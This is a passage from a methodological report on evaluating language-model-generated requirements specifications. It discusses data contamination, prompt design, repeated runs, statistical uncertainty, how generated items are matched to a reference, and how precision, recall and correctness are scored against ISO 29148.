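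Models can also audit a reference directly. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that found 12 defects in the ScienceAgentBench benchmark, all of which the benchmark's authors later confirmed. An audit of 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15, although experts still had to review the findings. This kind of audit would also suit a requirements reference, since a model can quickly list every condition that mixes AND with OR. It is better to use a model that is not being evaluated, because otherwise its own reading of an unclear rule may become the standard for the others.

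### Training-data leakage

A model may match the reference because the reference was in its training data, a problem researchers call leakage or contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition, but it cites a practical criterion for memorization, which is that a model has memorized a text if a prompt shorter than the text is enough to make the model reproduce it. Evaluators can test for this by giving the model the opening of a reference use case and checking whether it continues word for word. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against contamination, because a model can learn a document's content without its wording.

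Published specifications, such as those in PURE, carry the most obvious risk because they may have been in the model's training data. Evaluators usually can't check whether a particular document was. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) points out that developers often don't disclose training data, even for "open" models.

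The available measurements of leakage concern code. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) examined 83 software engineering benchmarks and found average leakage of 4.8% for Python, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages are low, but the study also found that leakage substantially affected evaluation results. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research that uses language models, identified leakage as a pitfall in 57% of the papers it covered. This figure is much higher because it counts affected papers, not leaked test samples. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for requirements documents.

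The Mess Management System may be the same software as FusionIIIT, whose code is public. If it is, the models may have been trained on that code. They probably had not memorized the specification, since none of them found more than half of its business rules.

Common systems cause a related problem even when the reference has never leaked. Textbooks, tutorials and student projects often describe library systems and online shops, so a model can write use cases for borrowing a book or paying a fine without reading the problem statement. A human analyst would legitimately draw on the same knowledge, but the score will overstate how well the model would do on an unfamiliar system. A simple control is to give the model only the name of the system, such as "university library system", and count the reference items it produces. If it finds 14 of 20 use cases from the name and 17 from the full problem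 statement, the problem statement raised its count by only three.

The safest reference is one that is unpublished or was finished after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A reference that is safe for one generation of models may not be for the next, so a published benchmark loses value over time. Models that can search the web need a further precaution. *SLR-Eval* ran its agents offline and gave them only project files from before each proposal. This stops an agent from looking up the experts' review, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

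With an older public document, evaluators can change an arbitrary detail in both the problem statement and the reference, such as three days' notice to four. A model that still writes "three" is probably relying on memory. Items labeled unavailable can also help detect memorization, and they require no editing. One correct guess at a local limit is weak evidence, but a model that gets several exactly right has probably seen the document.

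### Checklist for auditing a reference

1. Record who wrote the reference, when, for what purpose and whether it has ever been public. Note whether it describes the software as built or as planned.
2. For every empty field, find out whether nothing applies or the information is missing.
3. Put brackets in every condition that mixes AND with OR. List the cases in which the possible readings differ, and ask the owner for the right outcome in each.
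4. Compare each rule's description, condition and exceptions with one another.
5. Follow a few awkward cases, such as an overlong absence, through the use case, the rule and the workflow. The outcome, the responsible actor and the status of the request should agree throughout.
6. Check that each workflow's trigger comes before its first activity, and that no step depends on something that happens later.
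7. Have two people label every item and element as stated, inferable or unavailable before they see any output.
8. Run each model once with only the system's name, and compare the date of the reference with each model's knowledge cutoff.
9. If possible, give the scoring to people who did not write the reference.
10. Save a fixed version before the first prompt. If a later correction is necessary, log the reason and report the scores under both versions.

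## Prompting the models and repeating the runs

Once the reference specification is fixed, evaluators can write the prompt. Small changes to the prompt can change the scores a lot, so a comparison of models partly measures how well each one handles that particular prompt. The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues for software engineering studies that use language models cite research in which formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In the same research, how well a format worked for one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked for another.

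### Context and templates

Each model receives at least the problem statement. Evaluators can add a glossary, a list of actors or the organization's written policies, provided every model gets the same material. If they add the dining halls' refund policy, for example, they have to change the label on the maximum absence from "unavailable" to "stated".

Long documents may not fit in a prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches the documents for passages related to the request and adds only those to the prompt. The program can search ordinary text or a domain model, which is a structured description of the kinds of things in a system, their properties and the links between them. A domain model of the dining halls would record that a student can submit several refund requests and that each request has a status.

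A template makes outputs comparable. Without one, a model might describe the refund process in two paragraphs, and evaluators would have to decide what counted as a step. But a template also helps the model, since a field called "exceptions" prompts it to write some. It also adds a way to fail, because a model may give the right rule in the wrong format. Evaluators should count format failures separately from missing requirements.

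### Examples or background material

A few-shot prompt includes worked examples, unlike a zero-shot prompt. In *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*, a paper for the MoDRE 2026 workshop, Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi compared both kinds of prompt with retrieval from text and from a domain model. They ran 138 experiments with GPT-5.4, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models had to rewrite 98 requirements from an avionics standard in a template that allows any number of conditions but exactly one action. Some of the originals had to be split, so the human-written reference contained 146 requirements.

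The overall score runs from 0 to 1. It combines how accurately the model split the requirements (weighted 0.2), chose the form of each condition and action (0.4), and filled in the content (0.4). The table shows GPT-5.4's best score for each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Error-handling requirements | Communication requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Text retrieval | 0.72 | 0.66 |
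| Domain model | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Eight examples | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Eight examples and text retrieval | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Eight examples and domain model | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Darif and colleagues concluded that domain models improved on text retrieval too little to justify building and maintaining them, and their data support an even less favorable reading. The retrieval and domain-model scores in the table are the best of several settings, such as the number of passages retrieved. Averaged over all the settings, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 and 0.64 with either kind of background material, against 0.70 and 0.64 with none. The total of 138 works out to one run of each combination. Changing only the number and length of the retrieved passages moved GPT-5.4's error-handling score between 0.63 and 0.72, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance.

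The smaller models did worse throughout. Their best scores with examples alone were between 0.54 and 0.61. Mistral 7B scored 0.00 and 0.14 when given the whole domain model, largely because its output repeatedly broke the required format.

Examples raised GPT-5.4's content score on the communication requirements from 0.44 to 0.78, while its precision in splitting requirements hardly changed (0.80 to 0.82). For each requirement, a program picked the most similar ones from the rest of the same dataset and showed the model their reference versions. Part of the gain may be imitation, because the scoring was strict about wording. A model that wrote "error" where the reference had "detected error" lost the point. In an evaluation like the one by Gupta and colleagues, examples from the reference would also reveal some of the answers, so evaluators should take them from a different system.

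The finding about background material may not apply here either. The avionics requirements already contained most of the facts, and the models only had to rewrite those requirements. An organization's policies can help a model much more when it writes requirements from a short problem statement.

Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, had models write a specification from 90 app reviews, which is closer to that task. They used five small and already old models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini. They tried zero-shot and few-shot prompts, as well as prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, listed explicit constraints, or gave the model a role such as requirements analyst. One author rated the results from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

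Each combination of model and prompt averaged between 2.8 and 3.6. Averaged over the five models, the prompt styles ranged from 3.1 (zero-shot and constraints) to 3.3 (few-shot). That gap equals one point on one of the five criteria, from a single rater, so it is hardly evidence that one style is better.

Examples made more difference when the same models sorted reviews into feature requests, bug reports and others. Average F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but more than half of that gain came from Llama 2, whose F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.57. Llama 3's rose only from 0.72 to 0.74. Examples may mostly help models that don't follow the instructions correctly without them. If so, examples should matter less for the large models of December 2026. Dąbrowski and colleagues tested two larger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but only on linking developers' discussions to project goals and issues. Asking for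 step-by-step reasoning improved the precision of the links in three of four comparisons and reduced it in the fourth.

For a current model, a zero-shot prompt with a template is a reasonable starting point. Evaluators who want to use examples can test a prompt with examples as a separate condition and report both results.

### One call or several

If a single call asks for the use cases, business rules and workflows together, the model can refer to its own use cases when it writes the rules. But the output is long, and the model may shorten the later items or reach the output limit. Separate calls leave more room for each form, but a workflow may contradict a rule that was not in the prompt. A compromise is to ask for the use cases first and include the model's own use cases in the later calls. Any use case it missed may then be missing from the workflows too.

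*Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo, 2026) divides the work further, using separate steps to check whether a security control applies to the system, match the control to parts of the system, write the requirements and format them. When requirements come from a procedure like this, or from the interviews and revisions in *Agent4RE*, the score measures the whole procedure and not just the model.

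### Model version and settings

Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report the exact model version, the date of the run and every setting they changed, and recommend listing the defaults as well. A name like "GPT" or "Claude" isn't enough to identify a model, and the date is necessary because providers can change a service without changing its name.

Temperature, the best-known setting, controls how randomly the model chooses each word or part of a word. At zero, the model always takes the most probable option, but its output can still vary. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally probable options ranks first, and all the text after that may then differ. A temperature of zero can also make the text repetitive.

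Users can no longer turn down the randomness on many current models. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) identifies the remaining control as reasoning effort, which is how much intermediate work a model does before it answers. In that study's coding tests, higher effort made repeated runs more alike. Two studies of the same model at different effort levels may therefore not be comparable.

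### Why one output is weak evidence

Perez-Acuna and colleagues had four older models (Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen-2 72B, Mixtral 8×22B and GPT-4 Turbo) write security requirements for a car factory's logistics system, in 24 runs covering 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings. Experts judged 72 requirements valid, including those written by human analysts. On average, a single combination found fewer than half of the 72. All the runs together found every one but also produced 111 invalid requirements, so only 39% of the pooled list was valid.

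When the researchers ranked the requirements by how many runs had produced each one, the valid ones tended to come first. Pooling is therefore a practical option for an analyst with time to review a long list. It is less useful for judging completeness, because the list of 72 contained only requirements that some model or analyst had produced.

Repeated runs allow several measures of recall. Suppose one model writes business rules five times, and the runs find 3, 5, 4, 3 and 5 of the ten rules in the reference. Mean recall is 0.40, which is what a team can expect from one draft. If seven different rules appear at least once, pooling the runs gives a recall of 0.70. If only two appear in all five runs, the team can rely on the model for only those two. A study that reported only its best run would give a recall of 0.50.

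The gap between usually right and always right can be large even for the strongest models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 easy questions in groups of four similar ones. They ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would be right on every one of four tries. The averages for the five best models, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, were:

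- 96.9% on a single try
- 95.5% when all four tries at one question had to be right
- 85.8% when all four tries at all four related questions had to be right.

Most of the drop came from adding similar questions, and only a little from repeating the same one. A model could be reliable on one version and fail another that people would find just as easy. Most of these questions involved images and all had definite answers, so the percentages don't transfer to requirements. But evaluators should still run a few rewordings of the prompt as well as exact repeats. Settings also matter, as raising Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum reasoning effort increased its score on the strictest measure from 35.3% to 67.6%.

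Evaluators can also measure how much the runs agree on a single item. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the share of agreeing pairs among five runs. In an example where three runs require both a valid reason and a permitted duration for a refund, and the other two require only one of them, the group of three has three agreeing pairs and the group of two has one. Four of the ten possible pairs agree, so the score is 0.40. This measures stability rather than correctness, because five runs with the same mistake would score 1.00.

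The scoring can vary as well. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) repeats the generation and the scoring separately, five times each. When a model judge rescored the same output on a five-point scale, its highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 0.26 for GPT-5.2 and 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Without separate repeats, evaluators might mistake variation in the judge's scoring for variation in the generated output.

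Most of the extra work in repeating runs is matching the items to the reference specification. The four models in the Mess Management System study wrote 182 items in total, so five runs each would have produced roughly 900. Evaluators can limit this work by matching whole items in every run but checking their elements in only one or two runs chosen at random.

### How much 3 out of 10 and 5 out of 10 differ

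Gupta and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their counts are small, such as GPT-4o's three business rules out of ten and DeepSeek V3's five. A 95% Wilson interval gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in such a proportion. For a share *p* of *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

- For 3 out of 10, the center is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.356 and the margin is 0.248, so the interval is about 0.11 to 0.60.
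- For 5 out of 10, the center is 0.500 and the margin is 0.263, so the interval is about 0.24 to 0.76.

The two intervals overlap widely, but overlap is only a rough guide because both models were tested on the same ten rules. McNemar's test, one of those that Baltes and colleagues suggest, accounts for this by counting only the rules that exactly one model found. The best case for DeepSeek is that it found GPT-4o's three rules and two more. If the models were equally good, the same model would find both of those extra rules half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. So even in the best case, five against three is no real evidence that DeepSeek was better at business rules.

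The true uncertainty is probably even larger, because the Wilson formula treats the ten rules as independent draws from a larger set, but they come from one institute, one group of writers and one problem statement. If the problem statement leaves out the refund policy, for example, a model may miss several rules for the same reason. More runs would show how much each model's output varies on these ten rules, but the evaluation would need to include more systems to test whether the result holds elsewhere.

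### What to report

Single runs are still common. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks, 64% of which reported a single pass without controlling for randomness. They also cite an attempt to reproduce papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and supplied their materials, but only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results.

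Their guidelines require researchers to publish all prompts, with sensitive details removed, say whether the prompts were zero-shot or few-shot, and explain how they chose any examples. They also recommend describing how the prompts developed and keeping the full outputs. For repeated runs, they recommend reporting the spread as well as the average and justifying the number of runs, for instance by adding runs until the average settles. Five runs is a reasonable start for a requirements study, with more if the average is still changing by a whole item.

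A good record can be short, for example: "GPT-6.2 Astra through the OpenAI API, reasoning effort xhigh, other settings at their defaults, five runs on December 3, 2026, prompt version 2, no examples, one call for each form of requirement." It should be accompanied by the problem statement, the prompts and all five outputs, including any that did not follow the template.

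## Matching generated items to the reference and counting them

Evaluators have to decide which generated items match which reference items. Precision and recall both depend on these decisions, which are often debatable. For example, a model may write a use case called "Manage refund requests" where the reference has "Apply for Mess Rebate", and evaluators could disagree about whether the two match. Gupta and colleagues report how many reference items each model produced, but they give no rule for deciding when a generated item matches a reference item.

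### Pairing whole items

It is best to match use cases first by goal, meaning what the actor has achieved when the use case ends. Two use cases with the same goal can match even if their names and steps differ. Comparing the actors then helps to separate use cases with similar goals. A student looking up a bill and a caretaker looking up everyone's bills are different use cases, although a model might call both "View bill". For a business rule, the equivalent of the goal is the decision it controls, and for a workflow, it is the final outcome.

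A generated use case can still match a reference use case if it names the wrong actor. If the caretaker reviews refund requests in the reference, but the model writes that the warden does, the generated use case has the right goal and one wrong element. Treating it as unmatched would count one mistake as both a false positive and a false negative, and would leave its other elements unscored.

Xiao and colleagues use a similar order in UCRBench, where models recover use cases from source code. Their program first finds the reference use cases in the most similar code folders, then chooses the one with the most similar name, and then scores the actor. Starting with the code prevents the program from pairing use cases that have similar names but do different things. Evaluators who work from a problem statement have no code to compare, so they should compare postconditions as well as names.

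A workable procedure for two people is:

1. Number the items in both documents and hide the models' names.
2. For each reference item, list every generated item that covers it fully or partly.
3. For each generated item, look for anything in the reference that it corresponds to.
4. Label each pair as a full or partial match, with a one-line reason.
5. Compare the two people's lists and settle the differences before scoring any elements.

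Searching for a match to each reference item can give a different answer from searching for a match to each generated item. Suppose a model writes the rule "Only registered students can claim a refund." It corresponds to part of the reference's refund rule but doesn't cover that rule, which also deals with reasons and durations. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, handle this by asking a separate question in each direction. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for grading legal due-diligence work and compared them with criteria written by experts. For recall, a model judge decided whether any generated criterion covered a given reference criterion. For precision, it decided whether a given generated criterion corresponded to anything in the reference.

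Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 30 use cases with the 25 in the reference means considering 750 pairs. Karkehabadi and colleagues had a program shortlist the six most similar candidates for each criterion, so that the judge didn't have to consider every pair. Doing the same for each of the 25 reference use cases would leave 150 pairs. But if the right counterpart falls outside the shortlist, the evaluators will wrongly record the reference use case as missing. Two people can look through 30 use cases without a shortlist, so shortlisting is mainly useful for repeated runs or much larger specifications.

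### Partial matches

Evaluators also need a rule for counting partial matches, because the rule can change the result more than the choice of model does. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani et al., 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted requirements from descriptions of three robot systems. A model judge classified 24 of the 55 generated requirements as full matches to the reference, 21 as partial matches, and 10 as having no counterpart. Precision is therefore 0.44 (24/55) if only full matches count, and 0.82 (45/55) if partial matches also count.

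Some of the partial matches came from differences in the level of detail. In one system, Gemini split transport operations into small handling steps that the reference had treated as a single operation. A strict count would penalize this as if the model had misunderstood the task, while a lenient count would give a vague requirement the same credit as an exact one. Evaluators can publish both counts.

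Of the 71 reference requirements, 43 matched at least one generated requirement, for a recall of 0.61. This count differs from the 45 generated requirements that had a match because the judge could match one requirement with several. In such cases, the number of true positives depends on whether evaluators count reference requirements or generated ones.

### When items don't pair off one to one

Suppose the reference has ten use cases, including "apply for a refund" and "cancel a refund request". A model writes eight use cases. Its "manage refund requests" covers both of these, six others match one reference use case each, and one matches nothing. Evaluators can count this in two ways:

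- If each item can have only one partner, there are seven matches. Precision is 7/8, or 0.88, recall is 7/10, or 0.70, and F1 is 0.78.
- If evaluators count each document separately, seven of the eight generated use cases have a counterpart, and the output covers eight of the ten in the reference. Precision is still 0.88, but recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.84.

A model may instead split one reference use case into three, such as filling in the refund form, submitting it and receiving the acknowledgment. If each item can match only one other, this produces one match and two false positives. Counting each document separately gives three matched generated items and one covered reference item.

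Counting separately is usually fairer, since how to divide the work into use cases is largely a matter of taste. If each generated use case can match only one reference use case, as in UCRBench, a difference in organization can look like an omission. In one project, GPT-5 merged 19 small functions into a single use case, and the benchmark counted 73% of that project's user-level use cases as omitted. Some of those functions may have been present inside broader use cases.

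Separate counting can still inflate scores. A use case called "Manage dining-hall services" could appear to cover all 25 use cases in the reference, so evaluators should credit a match only where the text describes how the actor reaches that goal. Repetition can also raise precision. A model that writes one correct rule and five wrong ones has a precision of 1/6, or 0.17. If it writes the correct rule five times, precision rises to 5/10, or 0.50, although the output is no more useful. Evaluators should count such repeats as redundant, but accept a reference item split across several generated items if each one adds something.

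### Pairing the elements of a matched item

Within a matched item, evaluators also match and count the steps, conditions, actors and exceptions. The table compares the preconditions and main flow of the reference's refund use case with an invented model's version.

| Reference | Model's version |
|---|---|
| Precondition: the student has a valid login | Precondition: the student has an account |
| Precondition: the student is registered for meals | (missing) |
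| The student logs in; opens the rebate section | The student logs in and opens the refund form |
| The student fills in the form; gives a reason; enters the length of the absence | The student enters the reason and dates |
| The student submits the request | The student submits the form |
| (missing) | The system checks the dates against the term calendar |
| The system acknowledges the request | The system confirms receipt |
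| The system sets the status to "Under Review" | (missing) |

The model's version covers eight of the ten reference elements here, so element-level recall is 0.80. Five of the six elements the model wrote match something in the reference, so precision is 0.83. If each element could be matched only once, there would be five pairs and recall would drop to 0.50, because the model put several actions in one sentence.

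Evaluators can prevent this by splitting the reference into the smallest statements that can be checked separately, before they see any output. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in ReqClarifyBench. A model receives a request about one sentence long, asks a simulated user questions, and then writes a requirements document. The reference documents contain an average of 193 such statements per task. A model judge labels each statement as covered (1 point), omitted (0) or violated (−1), and the score is the average.

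The separate label for violations is worth copying because ordinary recall does not distinguish a missing refund limit from a wrong one. The wrong limit is more dangerous because a developer may implement it without asking, but will probably ask about a missing one.

However, the average does not show how many requirements received each label. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 0.727, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 0.577. A score of 0.727 could mean that the document covered 73% of the requirements and omitted the rest, or that it covered 86% and violated 14%. A team would treat those documents very differently, so evaluators should report the shares of requirements covered, omitted and violated along with the score.

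### Item-level rates for the Mess Management System

The table below shows precision, recall and F1 calculated for this report from the counts published by Gupta and colleagues, who do not report these rates. The calculation assumes that each matched item has one partner, because the paper gives a single number of matches for each model and form.

| Model | Use cases: precision / recall / F1 | Business rules: precision / recall / F1 | Workflows: precision / recall / F1 |
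|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.81 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 1.00 / 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 1.00 / 0.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 / 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.08 / 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 1.00 / 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.89 / 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.19 / 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.75 / 0.60 |

F1 equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of generated and reference items. Claude wrote 25 business rules and matched two of the ten in the reference, so its F1 is 4/35, or 0.11.

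Gemini has the highest F1 for use cases, DeepSeek for business rules and Claude for workflows. Any overall ranking depends on how evaluators combine the three forms. Pooling all the items puts Claude last, with DeepSeek at 0.74, Gemini at 0.70, GPT-4o at 0.65 and Claude at 0.63. Averaging the three F1 scores puts Claude second at 0.64, behind DeepSeek at 0.68 and ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini at 0.59 each.

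Pooling the items gives the most weight to the most numerous form. Claude's 25 business rules make up over 40% of its output, so their low precision reduces its pooled score. Averaging across forms gives the reference's four workflows as much influence as its 25 use cases. Neither weighting reflects how much the items matter to a project, so it is better to report use cases, business rules and workflows separately.

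### The selection effect

The scores for the text of the items need a different correction because they cover only the reference items that a model produced. As a result, Claude got the highest completeness score for business rules despite producing only two of the ten reference rules.

Multiplying the recall at the two levels gives the share of the reference a model covered. Suppose a model finds two of ten rules and includes 90% of their elements. If all the rules are the same size, it has covered 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the reference. A model that finds five rules and includes 70% of their elements has covered 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, almost twice as much, despite its lower recall on the matched rules.

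This changes the result for business rules in the study. DeepSeek found five rules and Claude found two, and DeepSeek also had the highest recall on the details of its matched rules. If the rules were of similar size, DeepSeek's output covered at least two and a half times as much of the reference as Claude's.

When items differ in size, evaluators should divide the number of covered elements by the total number of elements in the reference. For example, a model might find two of ten rules and cover 90% of the elements in those two. If the two rules have four elements each and the other eight have ten each, the model covers 7.2 of 88 elements, or 0.08 of the reference. If the two rules have twelve elements each and the others have four, it covers 21.6 of 56, or 0.39.

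Evaluators of text-processing software dealt with the same effect decades ago. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues (2023), in *The TACITUS System*, describe their program's results in MUC-3, a 1991 evaluation in which programs read news articles about terrorism in Latin America and filled in a database record, or template, for each relevant event. The organizers reported three sets of scores:

| Templates counted | Recall | Precision |
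|---|---|---|
| Events the program correctly identified | 44% | 65% |
| The same, plus events it missed | 25% | 65% |
| The same, plus templates for events not in the reference | 25% | 48% |

The events that TACITUS identified contained only about 57% of the information it should have extracted (25/44). Hobbs and colleagues took the large drop in recall as a sign that the program was failing on messages with many entries to fill in. The equal-size assumption can therefore mislead, because the missed items may be larger than the ones found. A requirements study could easily publish the same three rows, with the first covering the reference items a model found, the second adding those it missed, and the third also adding its unmatched items.

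A model may also find only the easiest items. If Claude's two rules were simple and DeepSeek's five included difficult ones, their scores on matched rules weren't comparable. Evaluators can compare two models on the rules that both found, but with counts this small there may be only one or two.

### Wrong, redundant or valid

Precision counts every unmatched item as an error. To separate the wrong, redundant and valid ones, evaluators need working definitions:

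- A wrong item conflicts with the problem statement or with what the owner wants.
- A redundant item repeats something already in the output, so nobody would lose information by deleting it.
- A valid item states something the system should do that the human writers left out.

In the robot study by Tagliaferro and colleagues, Gemini added a requirement to keep a safe following distance, which they present as an example of the model adding plausible constraints that the description didn't contain. The task asked for requirements from the text, so this was an error, but a customer might well want a robot that keeps its distance from people. Only the owner can settle such cases, so evaluators need a fourth label, "undecided", for items they haven't been able to ask about.

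The treatment of valid items can change precision considerably. Suppose a model's matched use cases contain 20 elements in total, of which 12 are in the reference, four are redundant, one is wrong and three are valid additions:

| Treatment | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Every unmatched element is an error | 12/20 | 0.60 |
| Leave out the valid additions | 12/17 | 0.71 |
| Count the valid additions as correct | 15/20 | 0.75 |
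| Count only redundant elements as errors | 12/16 | 0.75 |
| Count only wrong elements as errors | 12/13 | 0.92 |

The last two rows correspond to the redundancy and incorrectness scores that Gupta and colleagues calculated separately. A model with a precision of 0.92 for incorrectness may have an overall precision of only 0.60.

The published item counts can be used to test how much the treatment of unmatched items affects the scores. The most generous treatment excludes every unmatched item from scoring, as if all of them were valid additions. Claude and Gemini would then both have an F1 of 1.00 for use cases, erasing Gemini's small lead, which comes entirely from Claude having written two more unmatched use cases. For workflows, GPT-4o and DeepSeek would rise from 0.67 to 1.00, matching Claude.

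If evaluators left out every model's unmatched business rules, DeepSeek would still have the highest F1, rising from 0.50 to 0.67. GPT-4o and Gemini would reach 0.46. Leaving out Claude's 23 unmatched rules would raise its precision to 1.00, but its recall would stay at 0.20, giving an F1 of 0.33. DeepSeek's lead therefore doesn't depend on how strictly the authors judged the unmatched rules, although it is a difference of only two rules.

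Evaluators who want to reward valid additions should add them to the reference and rescore every model. Suppose two models each find five of ten rules, and one also writes three valid new ones. Against the extended reference of 13 rules, that model has a recall of 8/13, or 0.62, and the other has 5/13, or 0.38. This treats both models alike, but the scores then depend on which models were evaluated, because a model added later could extend the reference again and lower the other models' recall.

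### Leaving unmatched items unjudged

Deciding whether each unmatched item is valid takes time and often requires the owner. *SLR-Eval*, the benchmark based on expert reviews of design proposals, avoids this problem with a method from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Search researchers rarely know the relevance of every document in a large collection, so they can leave unassessed documents out of the score. SLR-Eval likewise neither rewards nor penalizes a prediction that matches nothing in the expert review.

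The scoring starts from the reference. Each criterion gets 1 point if the output satisfies it, −1 if the output contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. Criteria also have weights from 1 to 3 according to their importance. Related criteria form a group, and the group's score is the weighted average of its criteria. One group has criteria with weights of 2, 1 and 3, and an output that satisfies the ones weighted 2 and 3 scores:

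(2·1 + 1·0 + 3·1) / 6 = 0.833

With equal weights, satisfying two of three criteria would score 0.667. If the output contradicted the criterion with weight 1 instead of omitting it, the score would be (2 − 1 + 3) / 6, which is also 0.667. The groups have weights too, and the same calculation combines the group scores into a score for the whole task.

Replacing the weights with equal ones left the ranking of the 23 tested agents almost unchanged (a rank correlation of at least 0.993, where 1 means the same order). With more than 1,700 criteria, most differences in importance average out. In a study with only ten business rules, the weight of a single rule could decide the ranking, so evaluators should set any weights before seeing the output and also report the unweighted result.

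This scoring rule is a good choice for requirements when nobody can review the unmatched items, but it does not penalize padding. If an output contradicts nothing in the reference and all the weights are equal, the score is the same as recall. Claude's 23 unmatched business rules would not lower its score unless one of them contradicted the reference.

The contradiction penalty discourages some guessing. Grok 4.6, at high reasoning effort, contradicted an average of 2.1 criteria per task, which lowered its score from 0.304 to 0.223. But irrelevant or repeated items usually contradict nothing, so the penalty doesn't discourage padding like Claude's.

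UCRBench contains an extreme example of padding. For Xpipe, a program for managing remote computers, GPT-5 wrote 2,103 low-level use cases against 37 in the reference, including entries such as "Check GPU" and "Show loading". The model omitted only 5% of the reference use cases, so the output would look excellent if judged on recall alone. An analyst who spent half a minute on each use case would need more than 17 hours to read the list.

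Evaluators can measure recall within a fixed number of items, which limits padding without requiring them to judge every unmatched item. Karkehabadi and colleagues did this with their generated grading criteria. The full list covered 87.6% of the reference criteria, but the first 60 items, as ranked by a program that had no access to the reference, covered only 34.9%. An ideal choice of 60 would have covered the same 87.6%, so the drop came from the ranking. In a requirements study, evaluators could ask each model to list its business rules in order of importance and count how many reference rules appear among the first ten.

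## Scoring correctness, consistency and ambiguity

To score correctness, consistency and non-ambiguity, the raters in the study by Gupta and colleagues answered these questions about the items that matched the reference:

| Criterion | Aspect | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Grammar | Are there grammatical mistakes or awkward sentences? |
| Correctness | Logic | Do the steps come in a sensible order? Does the rule fit the way the system operates? |
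| Correctness | Terminology | Does the text use specialist terms correctly? |
| Consistency | Within an item | Do parts of the item contradict each other? |
| Consistency | Between items of one kind | Do two use cases, two rules or two workflows contradict each other? |
| Consistency | Across kinds | Do the use cases, rules and workflows agree? |
| Non-ambiguity | Clarity | Is the text specific enough to act on, without vague conditions? |
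| Non-ambiguity | Unstated assumptions | Does the text state its assumptions, or leave readers to supply them? |

The raters marked each aspect from 0 to 10 and averaged the marks to score the criterion. Marks of 0–3 are poor (critical elements are missing, incorrect or unclear), 4–6 fair, 7–8 good and 9–10 excellent (well structured, complete and precise).

Averaging can hide a serious fault. A workflow with perfect grammar and terminology but steps in an impossible order might get 10, 10 and 3, which average to a correctness score of 7.7. The wording of the scale also makes completeness part of every criterion, so a rater who notices a missing exception could lower the mark for non-ambiguity, although the omission already lowers recall.

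### Comparison with ISO 29148

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the standard usually known as ISO 29148, distinguishes requirements verification, which confirms that the requirements are well-formed, from requirements validation, which confirms that they define the system the stakeholders want. Stakeholders are the people and organizations with an interest in the system. In *System Requirements Definition*, Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan add that validation covers whether the requirements are achievable.

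The standard lists nine characteristics of a good individual requirement. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them and identifies three that readers can't judge from the requirement alone. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent in the Mess Management System study.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Text alone enough? | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Has only one interpretation | Yes | Non-ambiguity |
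| Complete | Needs no further explanation | Yes | Clarity, in part |
| Conforming | Follows the agreed template and style | Yes | Grammar and terminology, in part |
| Singular | States exactly one capability | Yes | None |
| Verifiable | Inspection, analysis, demonstration or a test can confirm it | Yes | None |
| Appropriate | Has the right level of detail and no unnecessary design constraints | Yes | None |
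| Correct | Accurately represents the stakeholders' need | No | Comparison with the reference |
| Necessary | Would leave a gap if removed | No | Comparison with the reference, in part |
| Feasible | Fits the technical limits, budget and schedule | No | None |

Gupta and colleagues' correctness score mostly measures whether the text is well-formed, whereas a requirement is correct under ISO 29148 only if it represents what somebody needs.

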